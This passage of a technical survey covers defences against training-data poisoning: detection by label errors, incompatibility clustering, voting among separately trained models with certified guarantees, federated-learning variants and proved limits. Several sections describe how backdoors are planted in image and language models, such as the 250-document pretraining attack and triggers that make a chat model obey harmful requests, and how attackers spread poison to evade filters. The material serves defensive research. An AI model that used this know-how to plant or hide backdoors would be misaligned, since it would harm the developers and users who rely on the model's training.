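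Contributor folds would work better if all 100 poisoned pictures came from one contributor. The model used to check them would not have learned the trigger, so it would give a high probability to "car" and the method would flag the label. It would also identify the 100 individual pictures, whereas the contributor's error of 24 per cent only shows a problem with that contributor's data as a whole. The method would again miss the poison if the attacker spread it over several contributors or used correct labels.

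Some of the examples that the method flags are correct. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports experiments in which the label errors the method found in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised. Some flagged examples may just be unusual or difficult, and an operator that deletes them all may remove cases that the model has few other chances to learn.

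### Data that does not help the rest

The methods so far detect poison by its label or by how much it harms a model's performance on a validation set. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) instead relies on the fact that a model learns little about poisoned data from clean data, and the reverse is also true. Its method needs neither a clean validation set nor a list of contributors.

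They start with a set of examples $S$ and a second set $T$, which may be empty. The operator draws a random fraction $\alpha$ of each class from the two sets together, trains a model on this sample $S'$, and measures the error on the whole of $S$. The average over many draws is the expansion error,

$$\epsilon(S \mid T;\, \alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim S \cup T}\big[\text{err}(A(S'),\, S)\big].$$

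When $T$ is empty, this is written $\epsilon(S; \alpha)$. The set $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if adding it doesn't reduce the error on $S$:

$$\epsilon(S;\, \alpha) \le \epsilon(S \mid T;\, \alpha).$$

Suppose $S$ is 1,000 clean pictures and $\alpha$ is a quarter. Models trained on 250 of them misclassify 8 per cent of all 1,000. If the operator adds 100 poisoned pictures and trains on a quarter of the mixture, the error on the clean pictures might rise to 9 per cent, in which case the poisoned set is incompatible with the clean one. Adding 100 clean pictures instead would probably have reduced the error.

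If clean and poisoned data are incompatible in both directions, and so are all their subsets, a mixture can always be improved by separating it. Let $U$ be the clean part of a mixed set $S$ and $V$ its poisoned part. The mistakes on $S$ are the mistakes on $U$ plus those on $V$, so

$$|S|\,\epsilon(S) = |U|\,\epsilon(U \mid V) + |V|\,\epsilon(V \mid U) \;\ge\; |U|\,\epsilon(U) + |V|\,\epsilon(V).$$

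The average error of the two parts is therefore no higher than the error of the mixture, so at least one part does at least as well as the mixture. The smallest set with the lowest possible expansion error must then be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. An operator could remove that set, look for the next one in the remaining data, and continue until the whole dataset is divided into pure subsets.

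Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so Jin and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with all the data and shrinks it:

1. Draw a random quarter of each class from the current subset and train the model on it for a few passes.
2. Compute the model's loss, a measure of how badly it fits, on every example in the dataset, and average this with the losses from earlier steps.
3. Make the examples with the lowest losses the new current subset, which is smaller than the last one.
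4. Repeat until the subset has reached its target size, then set it aside and start again with the remaining data.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. In the first round, the subset shrinks to about 18,750 pictures, then 12,500 and finally 6,250. A picture dropped at one step can return at the next if the new model fits it well. After eight rounds, each picture is in one of eight subsets. If the model in some round has mainly learned from clean pictures, cars labelled as birds have high losses and stay out of that round's subset.

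To find out which subsets are clean, the operator trains a model on each one and tests it on all the others. A model votes to keep a subset if it gets more than half of the examples right, and votes are weighted by the number of examples each model was trained on. The operator keeps the subsets that receive more than half of the total weight. If seven of eight equal subsets are clean, each clean one gets seven eighths of the vote, while the poisoned one can get only its own eighth. If five were poisoned, the clean ones would get three eighths and the operator would discard them. The method therefore assumes that less than half the data is poisoned. It also assumes that models trained on clean subsets get more than half of the examples right in other clean subsets, but not in poisoned ones.

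The second assumption puts unusual honest data at risk of removal. In the earlier example with two languages, a model trained on the more common language may do no better than chance on text in the other. If the algorithm gathers the less common language into separate subsets, the vote removes them as it would remove poison. Jin and colleagues assume that clean data is always compatible with other clean data, but this may not hold for non-IID data.

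The proof also covers a simpler case than the experiments. At the lowest poison rate on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 250 pictures, 5 per cent of one class. Each subset holds about 6,250 pictures, so none can consist entirely of poisoned ones, and the theorem's pure subsets never form. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the models vote on individual pictures instead. The algorithm runs three times to produce 24 models, and a picture is kept if most of them predict the label it already has. The half of each class with the lowest losses is kept regardless of the vote. This works if the poisoned pictures are concentrated in a few subsets, because most of the 24 models then never learn the trigger.

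### How well incompatibility clustering worked

Jin and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign pictures, with 5, 10 and 20 per cent of a class poisoned in most settings. They counted a scenario as defended if the attack's success rate fell below 1 per cent. This rate is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and as the attacker wants with it. The method defended 134 of 165 scenarios, but the paper's detailed results also include many attacks that failed when there was no defence at all:

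| Attack | Scenarios defended | Success already below 1% without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small trigger, one class relabelled as another | 22 of 24 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger, all classes relabelled as one | 12 of 12 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger, every class relabelled as another | 8 of 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger image as trigger | 12 of 24 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 41 of 45 | 13 |
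| GTSRB, small trigger | 17 of 24 | 8 |
| GTSRB, larger image as trigger | 22 of 24 | 5 |

Excluding these 29 scenarios, the method stopped 105 of 136 working attacks, which lowers its success rate from 81 to 77 per cent. In the standard test, with a small trigger and one class relabelled as another, every attack worked when there was no defence. The method defended 22 of the 24 scenarios in this test, while the next best defence, Activation Clustering, defended five. Activation Clustering groups pictures by the activity they cause inside a trained network and discards the smaller group. Such comparisons depend on the training settings. When Jin and colleagues trained the final model for twice as long, another defence, Spectral Signatures, succeeded in nine scenarios instead of one.

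The method defended 50 of 55 scenarios at the lowest poisoning rate, 48 at the middle rate and 36 at the highest. When it failed, it often removed little or none of the poison. In one CIFAR-10 scenario with 10,000 poisoned pictures, it left 9,027 of them in the data, and the attack succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time. For one pair of traffic signs, it removed none of the poisoned pictures at any of the three rates, although it removed several hundred clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it typically discarded about 3,700 clean pictures, which reduced accuracy from about 93 to 91 per cent. An operator can't tell from the number of discarded pictures alone whether the poison is among them.

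They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker runs the shrinking algorithm on the clean data, sees which pictures end up in which subset, and poisons some in every subset, much as a poisoner might spread its examples over many contributors. The defence still worked in 20 of 24 scenarios. The poison changes how the algorithm divides the data, so the attacker can't fully control where its pictures end up. However, this attack was aimed at the shrinking step, and an attacker who also planned around the vote might do better.

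### Attacks with correct labels or very little poison

The clean-label attack in the table takes pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, distorts them so that they are hard to recognise, and adds a pattern to the corners, but leaves the labels correct. Because the distorted aeroplanes are difficult to learn from, the network relies on the pattern, and later it labels other objects with that pattern as aeroplanes. The 41 successes in 45 include 13 attacks that failed even without the defence, mostly at the lowest poison rate. Jin and colleagues stopped 28 of the 32 that otherwise worked.

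Incompatibility clustering was less successful against Sleeper Agent, a subtler clean-label attack that adds no visible trigger to the training pictures. In the attack's original training set-up, filtering the data reduced the attack's average success rate from 49.1 per cent to 14.1 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for a model trained only on clean pictures. The filter used different training settings from the final model, which Jin and colleagues note is not how they intended it to work. When they used their own settings throughout, the attack succeeded only 4.5 per cent of the time even without a defence, so that test shows little about the filter.

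In *ASSET* (2023), Pan, Zeng and colleagues compared seven other detection methods in 56 attack settings. All seven missed a clean-label attack that changes a few training pictures with noise too faint to see. They also did poorly at very high and very low poison rates, such as 20 and 0.05 per cent. In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, 0.05 per cent is 25 pictures, a tenth of the smallest number of poisoned pictures in Jin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Pan and colleagues did not test incompatibility clustering, so we don't know from their comparison whether it would have detected so few poisoned pictures.

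Pan and colleagues' own method, ASSET, requires a small set of examples known to be clean, though these don't need labels. It trains a model to have a low loss on the clean set and a high loss on the whole training set. The two goals cancel out for clean training examples because they resemble the clean set. Only the second goal affects poisoned examples, so their loss rises and the operator can remove them. When there is very little poison, the second goal raises the loss on clean examples too, so ASSET first picks out a smaller group of suspicious examples and raises the loss only on those. Pan and colleagues report that only ASSET detected the noise-based attack, but this result comes from the tests they used to introduce the method, and an attacker who knew about the clean set might be able to make poison that resembles it.

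They also adapted the earlier detectors to self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns from unlabelled data, and each had an average detection rate below 26 per cent. Language models also learn mostly from unlabelled text, so some of the methods in this section are hard to apply to them. Confident learning needs a fixed set of classes to count errors, and the vote in incompatibility clustering compares a predicted label with a given one. An operator could compare losses instead, for example by checking whether one website's text is unusually hard to predict for a model trained without it. But text in rare languages or on specialist subjects would also be hard to predict, and the most harmful text on the site might be only a few sentences long.

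### When the data may not be pooled

All these methods examine training examples, but a malicious client in federated learning can present clean data for inspection and then send a crafted update. The server can rule this out only if the client commits to its data and proves that its update came from training on it, or trains inside an enclave. Otherwise, the server can test only the update, as in the methods that use other clients' private data.

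Leaving out one contributor at a time also conflicts with secure aggregation. If the clients start from the same model and send the same update each time, the server can recover every individual update despite the masks. For example, if three clients have updates 5, 7 and 9, and the server trains three models, each without one of the clients, it gets the sums 16, 14 and 12 in the first round. Each update occurs in two of these sums, so the total of all three updates is (16 + 14 + 12)/2 = 21. Subtracting 16 from 21 gives the first client's update, 5, and subtracting the other sums gives the other two.

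The server could leave out groups of clients instead. If it divides 20 contributors into four groups of five, it learns only each group's sum. In the earlier example, a model trained without the attacker's group makes about 220 mistakes on that group's 2,500 pictures, an error of 8.8 per cent instead of 5. The increase is still easy to notice, but it doesn't show which of the five clients is responsible. Only the clients hold the pictures, so they also have to measure the errors, and the attacker can report 25 mistakes instead of 120. To prevent this, the server would need to run the test in an enclave or on secret shares of data that the client committed to beforehand.

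RONI would need a small trusted sample for the baseline and the validation, and a way to train on each candidate example without revealing it. Multi-party computation could do this for a simple spam filter, but training a neural network this way would be even slower than the hidden accuracy tests in SLVR.

Confident learning is the easiest of the three to adapt, at least if clients are honest. The server divides the clients into folds, trains one model per fold on the other clients' data, and sends each client the model that has not seen its data. The client uses this model to compute the probabilities for its own examples. Each threshold $t_j$ is a sum of probabilities divided by a number of examples, and secure aggregation can supply both totals. It can also supply the table of likely errors, which is a sum of counts from all clients. Each client then deletes its own mislabelled examples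 without showing them to anyone. This would clean up accidental errors in a group of hospitals, but a poisoner would keep its poisoned examples and could distort the thresholds by reporting false totals.

Incompatibility clustering would require the clients to rank all their examples together by loss. The server could find the cut-off loss by repeated halving, as with the median. Each client would then train only on its examples below the cut-off. With the settings for CIFAR-10, the three runs take roughly 110 short training phases, followed by 24 longer ones for the voting models. Each phase would need many rounds of communication. A malicious client could claim a low loss for every poisoned example and keep them all in the subset.

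An enclave would avoid most of these difficulties. If every client encrypted its data for a single enclave, the program inside could run any of these checks on all the data and then train the final model on the examples that passed. The clients would have to trust the hardware and be allowed to send their data, even encrypted, to someone else's machine.

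## Voting among models trained on separate subsets

An operator that cannot find the poisoned examples can still limit how many models they reach. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data among many models, which vote on every prediction. Other methods compare subsets to remove the poison. DPA leaves it in the data, but the operator gets a proof that a small number of poisoned examples can't change the result.

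The operator

1. computes a number from each training example, divides it by $k$ and uses the remainder to assign the example to one of $k$ subsets
2. trains one model on each subset
3. shows each new input to all $k$ models and returns the class with the most votes.

Levine and Feizi assign each image to a subset by adding up its pixel values, dividing the sum by the number of subsets and taking the remainder. With 50 subsets, an image whose pixel values add up to 100,007 goes into subset 7.

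The number that assigns an example to a subset must depend only on the example itself. If the operator instead assigned examples to subsets in turn, an attacker could insert one at the front and move every later example to a different subset. When the number depends only on the example, adding or removing one changes only one subset. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each subset and fix the random seed. An unchanged subset then always produces the same model.

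### Half the margin

Suppose 100 models classify a picture. 70 vote for "bird", 20 for "car" and 10 for other classes. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its subset. At worst, that model switches its vote from "bird" to "car", which cuts the lead from 50 votes to 48. In this worst case, "bird" still wins 46 to 44 after 24 poisoned examples, and a 25th ties the vote at 45 each.

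In general, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and its strongest rival has $n_2$, then $r$ poisoned examples can't change the prediction as long as

$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

Such a guarantee is called a certificate. DPA breaks ties by a fixed order of classes, so the prediction also survives the 25th example if "bird" comes before "car" in that order. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it may move to another subset and affect two models. A result of 70 to 20 is therefore guaranteed to withstand 12 altered examples.

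The operator doesn't need clean data to use the certificate. If "bird" wins by 70 votes to 20 and the attacker added at most 24 examples, "bird" would also have won without them. The certificate guarantees only that the poison didn't change this prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, and an attacker with 24 examples may be able to change other predictions where the vote is closer.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. The operator counts the votes on the picture with the trigger in it. In the earlier yellow-square example, models trained without the poisoned pictures should still vote for "car". The proof also doesn't require examples to be independent. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*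 (2026) extends it to networks of connected items, as long as no item an attacker might poison can affect which subset another item goes into.

### The accuracy lost by splitting the data

Each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report the results below. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test pictures are still correctly classified and certified.

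| Dataset | Subsets | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
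| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on about 50 pictures each get 96 per cent right when they vote. For photographs, 1,000 pictures per model are too few. The vote gets 70 per cent right, while the network Jin and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 got about 93 per cent, though it had a different design. Nine pictures are only 0.018 per cent of the dataset, and the smallest attack in Jin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests used 250 pictures.

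With $k$ models, no certificate can exceed $k/2$, so a larger $k$ allows larger certificates. But each model then trains on less data, so the models disagree more often and the voting margins narrow. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 subsets lowered both accuracy and the typical certificate.

Levine and Feizi's method loses much less accuracy if the operator trusts the pictures and doubts only the labels. All the models can then learn general visual features from the whole dataset without its labels, and each uses only the labels from its own subset. With 1,000 subsets of CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0 per cent accurate, and the method certified half of the test pictures against 392 swapped labels. This version gives no guarantee against an attacker who alters the training pictures, for example by pasting yellow squares onto them.

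### Tighter certificates

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, make the certificate less pessimistic by using each example in several models. Suppose there are 200 models, each trained on a hundredth of the data, and every example goes to two of them. Poisoning an example can shrink the lead of "bird" over "car" by four votes if both of its models voted for "bird", but by only two if one of them already voted for "car". The operator knows which models share data, so it can add up the largest reductions that are actually possible. Compared with DPA, this raised the share of test pictures certified by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB, with the same accuracy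 on clean data, but it requires training several times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote between the two leading classes, in which every model chooses whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose the first vote is 45 for "bird", 25 for "car" and 30 for other classes. If 22 of those 30 models prefer "bird" to "car", "bird" wins the run-off 67 to 33, and its lead grows from 20 to 34. The attacker must then overturn this larger lead or keep "bird" out of the run-off.

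*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also tightens the certificate, for cases where attackers can only change labels. It uses knowledge of the models' internals instead of assuming that a single changed label can always flip a model's vote.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict an input correctly, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$. If this is true, voting among separately trained models comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models need as few examples as possible to predict correctly.

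### Groups of clients

A certificate that covers a limited number of poisoned examples is of little use in federated learning, because one malicious client can poison all its examples or send an update that isn't based on any data. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the clients into groups. In the main version, the server assigns each client to one of $N$ groups using its permanent user ID. Each group trains its own model by federated averaging or any other method, without sharing updates with other groups, and the $N$ models then vote. Since $m$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $m$ groups, the earlier calculation still applies. If 70 groups' models vote for "bird" and 20 for "car", 24 malicious clients can't change the prediction, whatever they send and however many rounds they take part in.

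FLCert suits secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of each group's updates, not the distances between clients or a score for each update. The masking protocol can therefore run unchanged within each group. Cao and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their proof allows any repeatable training method, and the masks cancel in the sum. A client with inconsistent masks could stop a round only for its own group, whereas in ACORN-detect it can stop the round for everyone. A server that compares group sums to find outliers also keeps individual updates hidden, but it combines the accepted sums into one model, so any poisoned update it misses affects the model that everyone uses.

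Cao and colleagues measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote is guaranteed to classify correctly whatever a given number of malicious clients do. They divided 1,000 clients into 500 groups and trained on MNIST. With 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy was 81 per cent when the digits were spread evenly among clients, and at most 74 per cent when clients held different mixtures of digits. A single model trained by federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one client is malicious.

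*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) used an earlier version that drew 500 random groups of ten clients, which could overlap. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 88 per cent with 20 malicious clients among 1,000, but it fell to zero with 61. With 61, about 47 per cent of all possible groups of ten contain at least one malicious client, and the small margin below half disappears once the certificate allows for the error of testing only 500 groups. On activity data from 30 phone users, with one model for every pair of users, certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious clients.

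The group sizes in these tests conflict with privacy. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, the average group has two members. Assigning them by user ID also makes the groups uneven, and about 14 per cent of clients would be alone in their group, where the "sum" is their own update. If an operator wants $s$ clients in each group, it can form $n/s$ groups from $n$ clients. Even if all the models agree, the certificate then covers fewer than

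$$\frac{n}{2s}$$

malicious clients, or a share of $1/(2s)$. With groups of 100, that is less than 0.5 per cent of clients. An operator with 1,000 clients could form ten such groups, enough to withstand four attackers.

Larger populations allow larger groups. Cao and colleagues also used posts from 80,000 Reddit users, divided into 500 groups of about 160. But they selected only 2.5 per cent of a group in each round, so secure aggregation would have combined the updates of about four people at a time. Selecting more users per round would protect their privacy better but increase their network traffic.

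Many models can be trained without giving clients more work, since each client trains only with its own group. When Cao and colleagues gave each client the same amount of work as in ordinary training, certified accuracy on unevenly distributed MNIST with 100 malicious clients was 73 per cent, one percentage point below the maximum. Making predictions does take more work, because each one requires all 500 models. A phone keyboard that runs on the device would have to store all of them.

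If groups are small, their models can also outvote honest minorities. In the earlier example with two languages, most groups of two, like most buckets of two, would contain nobody who writes in the less common language. These groups' models may all make the same mistakes in that language and win the vote. Larger groups reduce this risk.

### The 250-document attack

Developers train language models largely on web text, which an attacker can add to by publishing pages. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this text, but controlling that share becomes harder as datasets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600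 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and twice as much text for the two smaller sizes.

They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To test it, they compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger.

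A perplexity increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

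Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that comments planted in public discussions shifted the preferences of small models. After instruction tuning, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent remained in one with 1.3 billion. A backdoor can also become more effective after later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one type of attack on a 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time after pretraining and 8.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

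### A certificate against 250 documents

In the worst case, 250 documents land in 250 different subsets and each changes one vote. Every changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so the winner needs a margin of at least

$$2 \times 250 = 500$$

votes, or 501 if it would lose a tie. The operator therefore needs at least 500 models even if they all agree. If the votes split as in the example with 70 and 20, it needs 1,000.

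Dividing the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model into 500 subsets would give each subset 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, far too small to replace the original.

Certificates are more practical for fine-tuning, where each model starts with the same pretrained knowledge. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 subsets and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The vote chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool.

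One graphics processor, running the models one at a time, took 150 seconds to produce a response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning data. If the 250 documents were in the pretraining data, all 500 copies would start with the same backdoor.

For longer text, the models vote on each token and all continue from the winner. One changed token can alter everything after it, so the closest vote limits how secure the whole passage is. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes an attacker needs to produce a particular harmful token. In the example with 100 models, 25 changed votes can bring the runner-up level with the leader, but a token that starts with no votes needs 36 changed votes to win. In a separate test with 20 models based on Gemma2-2B, ordinary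 DPA certified the first token of 45 per cent of responses against five changes. Adding a run-off raised this to 91 per cent.

### Why splitting may still dilute the attack

The certificate assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a model, but 100 weren't enough in Souly and colleagues' tests. This suggests that splitting the data could protect a system against far more poisoned documents than the certificate covers, although they didn't test models trained on separate subsets.

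Suppose an operator splits the text for the 13-billion-parameter model into ten subsets of 26 billion tokens. If the 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly, each subset gets about 25. All ten models might remain clean, since even 100 documents failed to poison the smaller models that Souly and colleagues trained on similar amounts of text. However, the certificate for ten models covers at most four or five documents, depending on how ties are broken. An attacker who could predict the assignment might put all 250 into one subset, but would win only one vote in ten. If it takes 250 documents to poison each model, winning six votes would require 1,500 documents aimed at six subsets, or about 2,500 scattered at random. The operator could keep attackers from targeting subsets by including a secret key in the assignment rule.

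Splitting the data leaves the share of poison in each subset unchanged, so this argument works only if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. That same dependence on number makes a single large model vulnerable. The argument may not hold for very small subsets. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed, so a small model might learn a backdoor from fewer documents.

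Ghitu and Wicker provide some direct evidence from fine-tuning. To make models mention particular names, they poisoned 10 per cent of a dataset of human preferences, far more than a certificate for 20 models could cover. The most successful attack worked 48.9 per cent of the time on a single model and 5.7 per cent on a vote among 20. Splitting the data reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. However, the attack on the single model always succeeded less than half the time, so voting may have suppressed the behaviour even if each of the 20 models had learned it as well as the single model did.

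An operator could also apply FLCert's idea to web text by assigning whole websites to subsets. If all 250 documents came from one site, they would then affect only one vote, and a margin of three would be enough to withstand them. If an attacker could publish on 250 different sites, a margin of 500 would again be necessary.

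## Limits that have been proved

Researchers have proved limits on what any defence can achieve, in addition to the certified guarantees for voting among models. These limits concern honest clients with differing data, noise that clients add for privacy, and backdoors that a model's trainer hides with cryptography.

### An attacker that imitates an unusual client

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and the server knows that up to two of them may be malicious. Two clients pull the parameter towards 10 and eight pull it towards 0. If the two pulling towards 10 are malicious, the best value for the honest clients is 0. But those two may be honest clients with unusual data, and two of the other eight may be malicious. The best value for the honest clients is then the average of two 10s and six 0s, which is 2.5. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any value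 it picks will be at least 1.25 away from the best value in at least one case.

More rounds of training don't help the server tell the two cases apart, and neither does reading every update. The malicious clients can also report validation results that fit the data they claim to have. The proof assumes that the server has only what clients send, so a server with its own trustworthy sample, such as FLTrust's root dataset, might be able to tell the cases apart.

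Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this argument into a general lower bound. Let $L_i$ be the model's error on client $i$'s data and $L_H$ the average over the set $H$ of honest clients. They assume that for all parameters $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\, \lVert \nabla L_H(w) \rVert^2.$$

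$G$ limits how much honest clients' gradients can differ at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast that difference can grow as the model moves away from the best one. Earlier theory set $B$ to zero, which fails even for fitting a straight line. If one client's gradient is $w$ and another's is 0, the left-hand side is $w^2/4$, and no fixed $G^2$ can bound it for every $w$.

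Suppose $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and $L_H$ is smooth and bowl-shaped, with curvature at least $\mu$. Let $E$ be the error that an algorithm can guarantee, in excess of the best model for the honest clients. Then any algorithm needs

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

In the example, let a client that prefers the value $z$ have the error $(w-z)^2/2$. Then $\mu$ is 1, $B$ is 0, and $G^2$ is 18.75 if the two unusual clients are honest. The formula gives 1/8 × 2/6 × 18.75 = 0.78125, which equals $1.25^2/2$, the excess error of a parameter 1.25 away from the best value.

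### The largest tolerable share of malicious clients

When $B$ is zero, a defence may tolerate any malicious share below one half. The limit is lower for larger $B$ because a parameter may have little effect on many honest clients' losses.

Suppose three of twelve clients are malicious. Of the nine honest clients, three have a gradient of 3 and six have a gradient of 0. The average is 1 and the average squared difference from it is (3 × 4 + 6 × 1)/9 = 2, so $B^2 = 2$ permits this. The six clients with a gradient of 0 favour neither direction, so the server has to choose between three honest clients whose gradients point one way and three malicious clients whose gradients point another. In the full proof, the six clients have a very slight preference and the other two groups' targets can be arbitrarily far apart, so the error can be unlimited. The formula gives the same limit of 1/(2 + 2),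 or three clients in twelve.

The unavoidable error also rises steeply before that point. With 100 clients, $B^2 = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, it is at least 0.02$G^2$ with 10 malicious clients, 0.125$G^2$ with 20 and 0.75$G^2$ with 24, and no guarantee is possible with 25.

Allouah and colleagues show that existing methods can guarantee an error within a constant factor of this bound. The server first replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, a step called nearest-neighbour mixing, and then applies a rule such as the trimmed mean. However, the method tolerates a smaller share of malicious participants than the theoretical limit.

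They also trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of only one digit, and up to nine malicious clients that reversed their gradients. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with nearest-neighbour mixing. In another test, a linear regression model still trained successfully with seven honest and three malicious clients, although each honest client held only one example. The bound describes the worst data that a given $G$ and $B$ allow, and real data may be easier.

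The tolerable share would fall to 5 per cent only if $B^2$ reached 18, so a phone network in which attackers control far less than 1 per cent of devices is probably far from the limit. Ten hospitals with one malicious member reach the limit at $B^2 = 8$. The minimum error applies at any malicious share, but with one malicious client in 1,000 it would be only about 0.0001$G^2$ if $B^2 = 2$ and $\mu = 1$.

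For neural networks, whose errors are not bowl-shaped, Allouah and colleagues give a similar limit on how close training can get to a point where the gradient is zero. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates both limits for any distributed algorithm. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a lower bound of this kind with just two honest clients and one parameter.

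Nearest-neighbour mixing is expensive when updates are hidden. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compute the distances from secret shares, as in BREA. The server chooses each update's neighbours from the distances and retrieves the mixtures without telling the clients who was included. With $b$ malicious clients and up to $z$ that collude to spy on others, the protocol needs

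$$n > \max\{3b,\; 2(z+b)\}.$$

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the scheme withstands up to 39 colluders, provided the server doesn't collude with them. The server still learns the distances between all updates and between all mixtures. Each client's traffic grows with $n^2$ times the length of an update, where $n$ is the number of clients, so with 100 clients it is on the order of 10,000 updates. Egger and Bitar reduce this traffic by having clients estimate gradients from changes in the model's error, which requires sending far fewer numbers. They used this method to fine-tune language models.

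### Noise that gives attackers cover

Clients that don't trust the server can each make their updates differentially private by adding noise. This noise scatters the honest updates, so a malicious update can deviate further without standing out. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), by the same group, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, proves how much accuracy must be lost as a result.

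Each client holds $m$ examples, and everything it sends must be $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private with respect to any one of them. The server is honest-but-curious. For a model with $d$ parameters, the excess error is at least of the order of

$$\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{privacy and robustness}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot G^2}_{\text{robustness}},$$

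leaving out constants and logarithms. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both properties at once.

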